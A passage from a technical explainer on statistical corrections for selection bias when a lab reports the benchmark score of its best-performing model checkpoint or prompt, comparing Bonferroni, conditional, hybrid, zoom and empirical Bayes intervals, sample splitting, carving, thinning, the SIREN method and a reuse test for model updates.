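If the reader knows that the lab chose among eight fixed checkpoints, a Bonferroni correction gives a valid interval whatever the selection rule or the correlations between scores. It divides the allowed 5% error by eight, which widens the interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 2.73. For the winner at 82.4%, the interval runs from 77.7% to 87.1%. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over repeated searches, so coverage can be lower in some kinds of cases. In a simulation by Neufeld's team, 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the winner's true score 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the winner was not the truly best candidate.

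For an adaptive search, the correction has to cover every prompt the search could have reached, not only the ones it tested. A loop with twenty rounds of four prompts tests eighty, and correcting for eighty puts the lower end at 76.6%. But each round can end in five ways, with one of the four new prompts or with none of them, so the loop could have reached $5^{20}$ prompts, or about 95 trillion. Correcting for all of them widens the interval to 8.1 standard errors on each side and lowers the lower end to 68.6%, or to about 66% with exact binomial probabilities. Even this correction assumes that the loop used the selection questions only for scoring.

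A reader who doesn't know how many candidates the lab tried can still use the upper end of the naive interval, if the list was fixed and the standard errors are about equal. The truly best candidate's error has only a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors below zero, and the winner's error is never lower than that candidate's, as shown earlier. The winner's true score is therefore at most 85.7%, with 97.5% confidence.

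No similar lower limit exists, because enough attempts could produce almost any score. The reader can instead calculate how many attempts a score of 412 out of 500 would have taken. This table assumes independent candidates that all have the same true score:

| True score of every candidate | Candidates needed for an even chance of at least 412 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7 |
| 78% | About 80 |
| 76% | About 2,100 |

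A winning score of 82.4% could easily come from eight checkpoints with true scores of 80%, but almost certainly not from eight at 76%. If the scores are positively correlated, a search needs more candidates to reach 82.4%. A search that uses its errors on the test questions to write new prompts may need far fewer, because it can tailor the prompts to those questions.

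## Do other corrections from the same scores give shorter intervals?

When the lead is small, several other corrections applied to the same scores give much shorter intervals than the conditional one. For the winner at 82.4%, the conditional interval runs from 64.4% to 85.3%, a simultaneous interval from 77.8% to 87.0%, and a hybrid of the two methods from 76.6% to 85.4%. The shorter intervals guarantee only unconditional coverage, which is a weaker guarantee.

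Some of these corrections use every candidate's score. Suppose the eight checkpoints answered 412, 409, 405, 402, 398, 395, 391 and 388 questions correctly, with independent errors and a standard error of 1.7 points each.

### Covering every candidate at once

Simultaneous intervals cover the true scores of all eight checkpoints at once, including the winner's. Andrews and colleagues call this approach *projection* because the analyst builds a region for all the true scores and then takes the winner's part of it.

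If the eight errors are independent and normal, they are all within $c$ standard errors of zero with probability $(2\Phi(c)-1)^8$. Setting this to 0.95 gives $c=2.73$, or 4.6 points on each side. If the scores are correlated and the analyst knows the correlations, they can find $c$ by simulating the largest of the eight errors. At a correlation of 0.6, $c$ is about 2.61 and the interval is 78.0% to 86.8%. The Bonferroni interval from earlier, 77.7% to 87.1%, doesn't use the correlations and is only slightly longer.

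The width grows slowly with the number of candidates and would be only 4.1 standard errors on each side for a thousand. But it doesn't depend on the lead, so the interval stays at 77.8% to 87.0% even if the winner is 12 points ahead and needs no correction.

Part of the width is also unnecessary. As shown earlier, when the standard errors are about equal, the upper end of the naive interval is already valid for the winner, with a 2.5% chance of error, so only the lower end needs correcting. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier methods that use this asymmetry, and a simple version works here. A Bonferroni correction that allows the other 2.5% chance of error at the lower end puts that end 2.73 standard errors below the winner's score. The resulting interval, 77.7% to 85.7%, is 8.0 points long instead of 9.3 and is valid under any correlation between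 the checkpoints.

### Ignoring candidates that had no chance

A lab might include very early checkpoints that were never going to win. A simultaneous interval still widens to cover them. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* reduces this cost by splitting the error allowance in two. With a tenth of the allowance on the first step, the method works like this:

1. Find the half-width of a simultaneous interval for all eight checkpoints with a 0.5% chance of error. This is 3.42 standard errors, or 5.8 points.
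2. Keep every checkpoint within four times that distance of the winner, or 23.3 points.
3. Build a simultaneous interval for the remaining checkpoints with the other 4.5%.
4. Use this interval or the ordinary simultaneous one, whichever is shorter.

In the example, all eight checkpoints are within 23.3 points, so the result is the ordinary simultaneous interval.

The *zoom correction* of Zrnic and Fithian doesn't need to split the error allowance. It tests each possible set of true scores and keeps those that fit the data. In each test, a checkpoint's observed score may differ from its supposed true score by up to $r$ or half the supposed distance to the best checkpoint, whichever is larger. For a checkpoint far behind the best, this limit is so wide that the checkpoint almost never fails the test, which leaves nearly the whole error allowance for the checkpoints close to the best.

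The step-down version is simple enough to do by hand. To find the lower end:

1. Divide the error allowance by the number of remaining candidates, and find the half-width $r$ that goes with it.
2. Look at the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by $4r$ or less, stop and subtract $r$ from the winner's score.
3. Otherwise, remove that candidate, subtract from the allowance the chance of an error larger than $(\text{gap}-r)/3$, and go back to the first step.

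The factor of 4 comes from the least favourable case. Suppose the winner's true score is $r$ below its observed score, and another checkpoint trails the winner by an observed gap $g$. In the case that is hardest to rule out, that checkpoint's true score is $2(g-r)/3$ below the winner's. Half of this distance exceeds $r$ only if $g > 4r$. For the upper end, the threshold is $2r$, and the risk from removing a candidate is the chance of an error larger than a third of the gap plus the naive half-width.

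The procedure uses only each candidate's separate chance of error, so it is valid even when the relationship between the candidates' errors is unknown. A lab could apply it without the question-by-candidate table that the conditional interval needs. If the analyst knows the joint distribution of the errors, a version of the procedure that searches over possible values of the winner's score can use that information.

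In the running example, the last checkpoint trails by 4.8 points. It would have to trail by more than 9.3 points to affect the upper end and by more than 18.6 points to affect the lower end. So the zoom interval equals the simultaneous interval, 77.8% to 87.0%, or the Bonferroni interval if the correlations are unknown.

Now suppose the last five checkpoints came from early in training and scored only 50%. If we treat all the standard errors as equal, the procedure removes all five with a negligible penalty and stops with three candidates. The half-width falls from 2.73 standard errors to 2.39, and the interval becomes 78.3% to 86.5%. Removing five of the eight candidates raises the lower end by only about half a point, because including them had widened the simultaneous interval only slightly.

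The zoom method can also help a lab decide whether it released the right checkpoint. The same interval covers the true score of the truly best checkpoint, whichever that is. The method rules out only checkpoints that score more than $2r$ below the winner. Here $2r$ is 9.3 points, so it rules out none of the eight. Comparing the checkpoints' answers to the same questions might rule some out.

### Combining the conditional and simultaneous methods

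The hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues limits how long the conditional interval can get. The method first builds a wide simultaneous interval, then conditions on the winner's true score lying inside it as well as on the win. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) sets out the calculation and assigns a tenth of the error allowance to the first step.

For eight independent candidates, the first step gives 3.42 standard errors on each side, or 76.6% to 88.2%. For a supposed true score $\mu$, the winner's observed score must then lie between

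$$L(\mu)=\max\{r,\ \mu-3.42\sigma\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad U(\mu)=\mu+3.42\sigma,$$

where $r$ is again the runner-up's score. The analyst inverts the normal distribution cut off at these two points, as for the conditional interval, but with tail probabilities of

$$\frac{0.05-0.005}{2(1-0.005)}=0.0226.$$

The two steps together give 95% coverage, since 0.995 × (1 − 0.0452) is 0.95. The interval for the running example is 76.6% to 85.4%, and the median-unbiased estimate stays at 79.5%.

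The lower end of the hybrid interval is almost exactly that of the simultaneous interval from the first step. The conditional method alone would have put it at 64.4%. Sood compares the hybrid with a cruder method that computes a conditional interval with 4.5% error and a simultaneous one with 0.5%, then keeps their overlap. Sood proves that the hybrid is always at least as good but expects the gain to be small. The gain is small here too, as the cruder method also gives 76.6% to 85.4%, which differs from the hybrid interval by less than a tenth of a point.

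This table shows how the intervals change with the lead, keeping the winner at 412 right answers and every other checkpoint within 9 points of it:

| Method | Lead of 1 question | Lead of 3 questions | Lead of 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 79.1 to 85.7 | 79.1 to 85.7 | 79.1 to 85.7 |
| Conditional | 29 to 84.4 | 64.4 to 85.3 | 78.9 to 85.7 |
| Hybrid | 76.6 to 84.5 | 76.6 to 85.4 | 78.8 to 85.8 |
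| Simultaneous, locally simultaneous, zoom | 77.8 to 87.0 | 77.8 to 87.0 | 77.8 to 87.0 |
| Two one-sided bounds | 77.7 to 85.7 | 77.7 to 85.7 | 77.7 to 85.7 |

The hybrid is shorter than the ordinary simultaneous interval in all three columns. It is also slightly shorter than the two one-sided bounds when the lead is one question, but the bounds are shorter for leads of two to about 14 questions. At a lead of about 14, the lower end of the conditional interval also rises above that of the simultaneous interval. A lab that has trained eight similar checkpoints will seldom see a lead that large, so if it accepts coverage on average, the two one-sided bounds are usually its best choice.

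The hybrid also gives strange results in a near tie. As the lead shrinks to zero, both ends of the interval fall towards 76.6%. With a lead of 0.01 standard errors, which is possible for graded marks, the interval would run from 76.6% to 79.2%. This is shorter than the naive interval, even though such a small lead hardly makes the winner's true score easier to estimate. If two checkpoints tie exactly, there is no hybrid interval, for the same reason that there is no conditional one. Ties do not affect a simultaneous interval.

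### Shrinking scores towards the average

Empirical Bayes methods assume that the candidates' true scores come from a common distribution, called the *prior*, and estimate that distribution from the scores themselves. Berman and colleagues use a version that moves each score towards the average of all the candidates:

$$\hat v_k=w_k x_k+(1-w_k)\bar x,\qquad w_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}.$$

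Here $x_k$ is candidate $k$'s score, $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of that score, $\bar x$ is the average score and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. If the true scores vary much more than the chance errors, $w_k$ is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the score. The formula used earlier for Chatbot Arena variants gives the average size of this correction for the winner.

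If the prior is right and the errors are independent, no further correction for selection is necessary. An analyst's belief about a checkpoint's true score should then depend only on the prior and the checkpoint's observed score, so learning that it beat seven others should not change that belief.

In the running example, the eight scores average 400 right answers, or 80.0%. The variance of these counts is 72.6, and chance alone would produce 72.5, so the estimate of $\tau$ is almost exactly zero. The method therefore moves the winner's estimate all the way to the average, 80.0%. An interval computed from the same formula runs from about 78.8% to 81.2%, less than half as long as the naive interval.

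That interval is too narrow because its calculation assumes that the estimate of $\tau$ is exact. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the same as the errors, then in about one evaluation out of six the observed spread would still be no larger than expected from chance alone. With that value of $\tau$, the winner's estimate would have been 81.2%, at the very top of the interval. Eight scores are too few to estimate $\tau$ well, and the estimate is even less reliable with two or three.

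Shared questions move all eight scores together, so they add less to the spread between checkpoints than independent errors would. At a correlation of 0.6, chance explains only 29 of the observed variance of 72.6. An analyst who accounts for this would shrink the winner's score to 81.4% instead of 80.0%.

The method can also fail when the true scores don't resemble the assumed normal curve. Suppose the winner is a large model that scored 82.4% and the other seven are small models that all scored 70%. The lead is so large that the winner's score needs no correction, but the formula lowers it by about 1.6 points because it treats all eight models as one group and attributes part of the lead to luck.

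Andrews and colleagues found a similar problem in data on which neighbourhoods give poor children the best chance of a higher income. They ran simulations based on estimates for the top third of census tracts in each of the 50 largest US commuting zones. Empirical Bayes reduced the bias of the uncorrected estimates but did not eliminate it. On the real data, their own intervals also implied much more uncertainty than the empirical Bayes ones.

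A lab with hundreds of similar prompts could estimate the prior for shrinkage fairly well. With eight checkpoints, shrinkage gives a sensible single estimate but not a trustworthy interval. RULER's bootstrap adjusts the score without assuming a prior, but it gives no interval for the adjusted score.

### What published comparisons found

Zrnic and Fithian simulated 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with 90% intervals and 100 trials per setting. Some candidates tied for best, and the rest trailed by four or eight times the half-width of a simultaneous interval. The zoom interval was never longer than the locally simultaneous one, and it was much shorter when the gap was four half-widths. The hybrid interval was about as short as the zoom interval but did worse with many candidates. Conditional intervals were often very wide, and their widths varied a lot.

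These gaps are far larger than those between neighbouring checkpoints. With ten independent candidates, four half-widths is about ten standard errors, or 17 points on the 500-question test. The simulation therefore shows how well the zoom correction discounts candidates that are far behind, but gives little evidence about how it performs when candidates are similar.

Zrnic and Fithian's tests on AI leaderboards are more realistic. One used the accuracy of image-recognition models on ImageNet, and the other used votes from Chatbot Arena, which GPT-4o led. The models' scores are correlated in ways that are hard to measure, so they assumed nothing about the correlations and compared only methods that allow this. The zoom interval was clearly shorter than the Bonferroni interval in all four comparisons. When they ranked the chatbots by share of votes won, the zoom correction cut the list of possible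 best models from nine to six. When they used the site's usual ratings, it cut the list from two to one. Public leaderboards contain many weak models, so the zoom correction suits them better than it suits a lab's own checkpoints.

Perry and colleagues compared the hybrid with locally simultaneous inference for independent normal scores. They varied the number of candidates and the true advantage of one of them, and the locally simultaneous interval was longer on average in every setting. With 100 candidates, they also calculated the shortest interval centred on the winner's score that has 95% coverage. Analysts can't compute this ideal interval in practice because it depends on the true scores. The hybrid did so well against it that they see little value in searching for better intervals centred on the winner's score.

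The running example shows how centring an interval on the winner's score makes it longer than necessary. If all eight checkpoints are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.33 to 2.73 standard errors in 95% of evaluations. An analyst who knew this could report 77.7% to 81.8%, which is about 4 points long. The shortest centred interval with the same coverage would be 78.2% to 86.6%, about 8 points long, and most of its upper half would be useless because the winner's score is almost always too high.

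Berman and colleagues asked when a correction is worth making. They separate the winner's overstatement from its *regret*, which is how far its true score falls below the highest true score among the candidates. Suppose the winning checkpoint's true score is 80% and the best checkpoint's is 81%. The observed 82.4% then overstates the winner's true score by 2.4 points, and the regret is 1 point. Correcting the reported score changes the forecast for the winner but doesn't reduce the regret, because the lab still releases the same checkpoint.

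Their main simulations had two treatments, 20 to 100 people in total and 20,000 repetitions per setting. No method was best for every purpose. Shrinkage had low typical (mean squared) error for the chosen treatment when the treatments were equal, and the uncorrected score had the lowest when one was far better. For coverage, they recommend the hybrid or a method of their own when the gap between treatments is moderate, and the naive interval when it is large. With yes-or-no outcomes, the hybrid's coverage was too low in small samples. Shrinkage had the lowest error in simulations based on a commercial A/B testing platform, where most of the true effects were zero or small.

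Their recommendations don't transfer directly to AI tests, because they base them on the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. They call a ratio of 0.2 small. On a 500-question test where models score about 82%, that ratio is a gap of 7.6 points, or 4.5 standard errors. In their largest simulated experiment, it was only 1.4 standard errors. They recommend the uncorrected score when the gap is at least about 2.5 to 5.7 standard errors, depending on the sample size. That is 4 to 10 points on the 500-question test, so the eight checkpoints correspond to their case of equal or nearly equal treatments.

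A correction can also make a decision harder. Berman and colleagues point out that removing bias usually adds variance. A company comparing a new version with its current one may then be unable to show a real improvement.

### Which kind of coverage should a lab report?

The shorter intervals are useful only to someone who accepts unconditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues argue against accepting it because the errors can be concentrated in the cases where the analyst picked the wrong candidate. In their Bonferroni simulation, overall coverage was 98.3%, but virtually all the misses were in those cases. They add that unconditional coverage gives no obvious way to compute a p-value for the chosen candidate, though they acknowledge room for disagreement.

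Andrews and colleagues think the choice between conditional and unconditional coverage depends on how people will use the result. They prefer conditional coverage for the fundraising experiment, because a charity would want to know about the particular letter that won. For the neighbourhood data, they prefer unconditional coverage, because the aim is to judge a policy of choosing the top third of places, and exactly which places made the list matters little.

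*Locally Simultaneous Inference* reports that Goeman and Solari proved that for every conditional method there is a simultaneous method with at least as much power. Perry and colleagues reply that the proof's comparison also includes conclusions about candidates that nobody selected. The proof therefore doesn't show that simultaneous intervals are shorter for the winner.

In the running example, the conditional interval extends down to 64.4%, a true score at which the checkpoint would essentially never have won. For a lab that knows its checkpoints are similar, the interval is much longer than necessary because it covers a case that will never happen.

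Milder cases do happen, though. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 3.4 points worse than seven equally good ones. It would win about once in 500 evaluations, and the simultaneous interval would contain its true score in fewer than half of those wins. Someone who sees all 500 evaluations can ignore this, but it matters to someone who sees only that checkpoint's wins.

A lab that makes a claim about a named model therefore needs conditional coverage, because its customers will use that model and the lab may have published the comparison only because that model won. When the lead is too small for a useful conditional interval, the lab can report the shorter simultaneous interval if it says that the 95% coverage applies across all possible winners and is not guaranteed for the named model.

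Unconditional coverage suits a reader who goes through many claims, such as an auditor checking 200 leaderboards. If each leaderboard has a valid 95% interval, the auditor should expect at most ten intervals to miss the true score, and shorter intervals make the rest more informative. This holds only if the auditor chose the leaderboards without regard to which models won. In a collection of press releases, where each developer announces only its own wins, more than 5% of the intervals could miss on average.

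## Is it better to test the winner on fresh questions?

Testing the winner on fresh questions is usually better when its lead is small. A score on questions that weren't used to choose the winner needs no correction for selection, and a modest number of them can give a shorter interval than the conditional method gives with the original 500. A lab that can't get new questions can hold back some of its existing ones when choosing the winner.

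### Choosing on one half and reporting on the other

*Sample splitting* divides the questions at random before anyone looks at a score. In the running example, the lab would score all eight checkpoints on 250 questions, pick the best, and score only that one on the other 250. If it gets 82.4% on those, the standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the same score on all 500 questions, and the ordinary 95% interval is 82.4% plus or minus 4.7 points.

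That interval runs from 77.7% to 87.1%, the same as the Bonferroni interval for eight checkpoints scored on all 500 questions, but it also has conditional coverage. Among the reruns in which the fifth checkpoint wins on the first half, its score on the second half still equals its true accuracy on average.

The argument doesn't depend on how the lab made its choice. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the selection can be improvised and unrecorded. The engineers could read transcripts, drop a checkpoint they dislike and change their minds, as long as they use only the first half. The other methods in the earlier comparisons allow this only with a list of candidates or a system that someone can rerun.

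Splitting has two drawbacks, which Andrews and colleagues describe for the general case. One is that the choice is noisier because it uses less data. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 2 points better than another and their scores have a correlation of 0.6. The worse one scores higher about 9% of the time with 500 questions and about 18% with 250. A wrong pick loses only 2 points of accuracy, so halving the data lowers the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average.

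The other drawback is a wider interval. If the lab had fixed the checkpoint in advance, all 500 questions would have given plus or minus 3.3 points instead of 4.7. Moving questions from one part to the other reduces one drawback but worsens the other. Choosing on 400 and reporting on 100 gives plus or minus 7.5 points, and choosing on 100 and reporting on 400 gives 3.7.

The lab also needs 2,250 evaluations instead of 4,000, because it scores seven of the eight checkpoints on only half the questions.

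### When held-out questions stop being fresh

The guarantee covers only one test on the second half. If the lab dislikes the result and tests another checkpoint on the same 250 questions, those questions become part of the selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* cites theory showing that repeatedly using the same validation data can invalidate the usual guarantees unless the protocol controls how much information leaks.

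Selecting again on the held-out half can bias the reported score as much as the original selection did. Suppose a lab tests four equally good finalists on the held-out half and announces the best score. If their errors are independent, that score is too high by 1.03 × 2.4, or about 2.5 points, on average. Publishing the held-out result only when it is good has a similar effect, even with a single finalist.

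Questions can also be linked without being reused. If five questions come from each reading passage and the lab splits them at random, most passages will have questions in both halves. A checkpoint that won because it happened to suit those passages will do well on the second half too. To support a claim about new passages, the lab has to put all of a passage's questions in the same half.

The lab also has to split the questions before it picks a winner. If it has already picked one using all 500 questions, it can't split them afterwards, because luck on both halves helped the winner.

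### Carving: using the first half again

Sample splitting uses the first half's scores to choose the winning checkpoint but leaves them out of the confidence interval, even though they also contain information about how good the winner is. *Data carving*, from the theory of Fithian and colleagues, chooses the winner on the first part of the questions, then estimates its true score from all the questions, conditioning on the first-part win.

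The calculation resembles the conditional interval, with a softer cutoff. Suppose the candidates' errors are independent and the lab chose on a fraction $f$ of the questions, where the runner-up scored $r_1$. Let $t$ be the winner's score on all the questions and $\sigma$ the standard error of that score. Given the win, the density of $t$ is proportional to

$$\varphi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\,\Phi\left(\frac{t-r_1}{\sigma\sqrt{(1-f)/f}}\right).$$

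The second factor is the chance that a candidate with an overall score of $t$ would have beaten $r_1$ on the first part. It rises gradually from 0 to 1. As $f$ approaches 1, the rise becomes a jump at $r_1$, which gives the truncated normal again.

Suppose the winning checkpoint got 208 of the first 250 questions right and the runner-up got 206. The winner then got 204 of the second 250 right, for the same total of 412. The split interval uses only the second 250 questions and runs from 76.9% to 86.3%. The carved interval runs from 76.6% to 85.0%, about one percentage point shorter, with a median-unbiased estimate of 81.0%. If the winner had been far ahead on the first half, carving would have recovered nearly all of the precision lost by splitting.

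Very close leads do little harm here, because the second half contributes all its information however narrow the win on the first half.

Carving is more precise but less flexible, because it needs an exact description of how the lab chose the winner on the first part. It can't be used if that search wasn't recorded. Neufeld and colleagues add that software for carving is generally not available. Andrews and colleagues found the best possible version hard to compute when candidates' scores are correlated, and they offer a simpler one that still performs better than ordinary splitting.

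A lab can also carve after it has chosen a winner. If it used all 500 questions to choose and later tests the winner on 250 new ones, the formula applies with $f = 500/750$.

### Thinning: splitting a score instead of the questions

Sometimes the analyst has one total per candidate and no question-level marks to divide. *Data thinning* splits the total itself by adding random noise. For a normal score $Y$ with true value $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$, the analyst picks a share $\varepsilon$ for selection and draws noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. The two parts are

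$$Y^{\text{sel}}=\varepsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y^{\text{inf}}=Y-Y^{\text{sel}}.$$

The covariance of $Y^{\text{sel}}$ and $Y^{\text{inf}}$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ from the score minus the same amount from the noise, which is zero. For normal variables, this makes them independent. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest $Y^{\text{sel}}$ and estimates its true score as $Y^{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the standard error is 2.4 points, the same as for a 250/250 split. Thinning therefore lets the analyst divide information between selection and estimation when the questions can't be split, but it doesn't recover lost information.

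The cancellation works only if the analyst uses the right variance. If the analyst's standard error is 20% too small, the noise is too weak and the two halves have a correlation of about 0.22. With eight equally good, independent candidates, about 0.7 points of the original 2.4-point overstatement would then remain. When candidates share questions, their noise must also have the same correlations as their scores.

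Nobody can thin a single right-or-wrong answer into two independent, informative parts. A binomial count can be thinned, but this is the same as sample splitting. For 412 right answers out of 500, for example, the analyst draws 250 of the 500 answers at random and counts the right ones. A lab with question-level marks should split the questions the same way for every checkpoint, which also keeps the checkpoints' shared errors together. If the lab thinned each checkpoint's total separately, one checkpoint's half for choosing the winner would share some questions with another's half for reporting the score.

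*Randomized conditional inference* modifies thinning in the same way that carving modifies splitting. The analyst chooses the winner on noisy scores, then computes the interval from the full original scores, conditioning on the noisy choice. According to Neufeld and colleagues, very little noise can shorten the intervals drastically. But a company would have to release the checkpoint that won after the noise was added. If a different checkpoint had the highest original score, that decision may be hard to explain to the people who trained it.

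### SIREN: averaging over many splits

A single split also leaves the answer to chance, because another random division might pick another winner. SIREN, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeats the split and averages. It is meant for prompt optimizers and similar tuning programs, and it starts once the tuner has finished on its own set of questions. In the main experiments, it works like this:

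1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept, and take a pool of questions that the tuner never used.
2. Split the pool at random into a choosing half and a reporting half.
3. Score every prompt on the choosing half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Average the prompts' scores on the reporting half, using those weights.
5. Repeat for ten splits and average the ten results.

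The weights come from the *softmax* function. If prompt $k$ scores $s_k$ on the choosing half, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$q_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the top prompt, and a large one spreads it across more prompts. Softmax weights change gradually, which matters for the confidence interval because each question's effect on the final number then has a simple approximation. If the method picked only the top prompt, changing one answer could change which prompt is picked and make the result jump.

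Each question can affect the result in two ways, by changing the scores on the reporting half or the weights from the choosing half. For question $i$ and $R$ splits, the combined effect is

$$\hat\psi_i=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[\underbrace{\hat q_r^{\top}\,\hat\Gamma^{T}_{ir}}_{\text{reporting}}+\underbrace{\hat T_r^{\top}\,Dg(\hat S_r)\,\hat\Gamma^{S}_{ir}}_{\text{choosing}}\Big].$$

Here $\hat q_r$ is the vector of weights in split $r$, and $\hat S_r$ and $\hat T_r$ are the vectors of the prompts' scores on the choosing and reporting halves. $Dg$ is the derivative of the softmax. Each $\hat\Gamma$ is the vector of the prompts' marks on question $i$ minus their averages, scaled up for the size of the half. It is zero when question $i$ is in the other half.

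A *multiplier bootstrap* turns these effects into an interval. The computer subtracts the average effect from each question's effect, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and averages the products across questions. It does this 2,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much the result would vary with a new pool of questions. This doesn't require rerunning the tuner. In one simulated case, the calculation took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 for resampling the questions and repeating all the splits.

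In simulations with $\tau$ at 0.1, pools of 100 to 2,000 questions and shortlists of two to ten prompts, the 95% intervals had coverage between 93.9% and 95.9%. A second simulation compared softmax weights with picking the top prompt outright. With two prompts and 500 questions, coverage for the outright pick fell to 89.8% when the prompts' true scores were roughly 4 to 6 points apart, because the bootstrap does not capture the jumps between winners. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

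### What SIREN's number describes

SIREN's interval covers the performance of a rule that weights the prompts on a given shortlist by their scores on half the pool, then deploys one at random according to those weights. It doesn't cover the true score of the prompt that came first.

The difference can be large. The main experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. In the running example, the best of the eight checkpoints scored 82.4% and the worst 77.6%, but the best would get only about 5% more weight. A lab that releases the top checkpoint isn't following this weighting rule. If the lab treated the eight as a shortlist, SIREN would report about 80.0%, which is their average score.

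This affects how to read the paper's most striking results. The experiments tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with two tuners and four budgets. The researchers checked whether tuning beat the default prompt in each of the 176 combinations. The winner's score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 combinations, and SIREN did in 167. In one math run with Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% and the winning prompt 21.4%, but SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, so the apparent gain became a small loss.

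But the reference was the performance of SIREN's own soft rule. When the researchers compared each method with fresh-data performance under its own rule, the winner's score had an average error of 0.22 points and SIREN's had 0.24, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. So the changed verdicts came mostly from evaluating a different rule. There was little luck to remove, because the tests used more than 1,000 questions and at most ten prompts.

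SIREN is better suited to comparing tuners than to certifying a release. One simulation compared two equally good systems, one reporting the best of 50 prompts and the other the best of three. The first had the higher score 94% of the time, but SIREN's intervals for the two overlapped in every trial. For a claim about a named checkpoint, a single split is simpler, and its interval covers the right quantity.

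### When the winner's luck makes a test safer

After choosing a checkpoint, a lab often trains it further and has to decide whether to release the update. The usual advice is to throw away the old scores and test both models on new questions. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the old scores can be safe to reuse for this decision.

The gain is the update's score minus the old model's, so luck in the old model's score makes the update look worse. With eight equally good checkpoints and a correlation of 0.6, the winner's score is 1.5 points too high on average. An equally good update that shares none of this luck would appear to lose 1.5 points on the same questions.

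Reusing the old questions also saves evaluations, because the lab already has the old model's answers. With 256 new evaluations, the lab can compare the two models on 256 old questions, but on only 128 new ones, because both models must answer each new question.

An average bias in the safe direction doesn't by itself limit how often bad updates pass, so Chen and Li use an exact test. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the old model got wrong and the update gets right (repairs), and $c$ the number that went the other way (regressions). If the update is no better, each disagreement has at most an even chance of being a repair. The p-value is the chance of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ fair coin tosses:

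$$p=2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}.$$

The lab accepts the update if $p$ is at most 0.05. With 59 disagreements, that requires at least 37 repairs and at most 22 regressions, a gain of at least 3 percentage points on 500 questions.

The proof shows that when the test reuses the selection questions, selection can bias it only against the update. A question that exactly one of the two models got right is either a repair (the update got it right) or a regression (the old model did). A repair leaves the old model with one fewer right answer than a regression would, and so with a smaller chance of winning the original selection. Knowing that the old model won therefore makes many repairs less likely. This holds for any correlation between the candidates' answers to the same question, so the lab doesn't have to estimate it. An update that is no better than the old model passes at most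 5% of the time, whichever checkpoint won.

The guarantee requires *preassignment*, which means that the lab must fix the training recipe, data and random seeds for every candidate's update without using the selection scores, although it needs to train only the winner's update. Training on the questions that the winner missed would break this condition, and the paper gives a counterexample in which using the selection results makes the test fail. The questions must also be drawn independently and marked right or wrong, and the lab must have chosen the candidate with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties. The 5% applies to one update, so errors can accumulate over a series of releases.

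Chen and Li ran two planned experiments in which half the updates used a sound recipe and half used recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. One used Banking77, and the other asked models to produce inflected word forms. The reuse test combined the 256 selection questions with new ones when the budget allowed, and the comparison was a test on new questions with the same number of evaluations:

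| Policy | Banking77: sound updates accepted | Bad recipes accepted | Accuracy | Inflection: sound updates accepted | Bad recipes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse test | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 79.0% | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 62.0% |
| Fresh test | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 78.8% | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 62.3% |
| Always update | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 62.2% | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 60.1% |
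| Never update | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 73.6% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 57.5% |

The one accepted update from a bad recipe turned out to be 1.9 points better on separate test questions.

Neither experiment shows that reuse gives better accuracy than fresh testing at the same budget. Accuracy with reuse was 0.23 points higher on Banking77 (95% interval for the difference −0.90 to 1.36) and 0.22 points lower on inflection (−0.72 to 0.27). In 112 earlier inflection runs, it was 1.03 points higher with reuse, but that comparison was retrospective and every update in those runs was an improvement.

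Reusing the selection questions helps only if the benefit of having more questions outweighs the old model's luck on them. By the paper's approximation, when the budget equals the number of selection questions, reuse detects improvements better if the luck is less than about 29% of the true gain. If the luck is 1.5 points, the update must be more than about 5 points better for reuse to have the advantage, so a lab hoping to confirm a 2-point gain would do better to use new questions.

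Reuse has a clearer advantage when the lab can stop early. A question that the old model got right can't become a repair, so the lab can often tell partway through testing a bad update that the remaining answers can't make it pass. On Banking77, stopping at that point would have avoided 96 of the 256 evaluations on average, compared with 48 for the fresh test, without changing any decision.

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, not an interval for the gain, and it doesn't correct the overstatement in the old model's published 82.4%.

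### How many new questions is the correction worth?

The conditional interval needs no new evaluations, so a fair way to compare it with a fresh test is to calculate how many new questions would give an interval of the same length. For a score near 82.4%, a fresh test with $m$ questions gives a 95% interval about $149/\sqrt{m}$ percentage points long.

| Lead on 500 questions | Conditional interval, independent scores | New questions for the same length | Conditional interval, correlation 0.6 | New questions for the same length |
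|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% to 84.4% | Fewer than 10 | 61% to 85.2% | About 40 |
| 3 | 64.4% to 85.3% | About 50 | 74.9% to 85.7% | About 190 |
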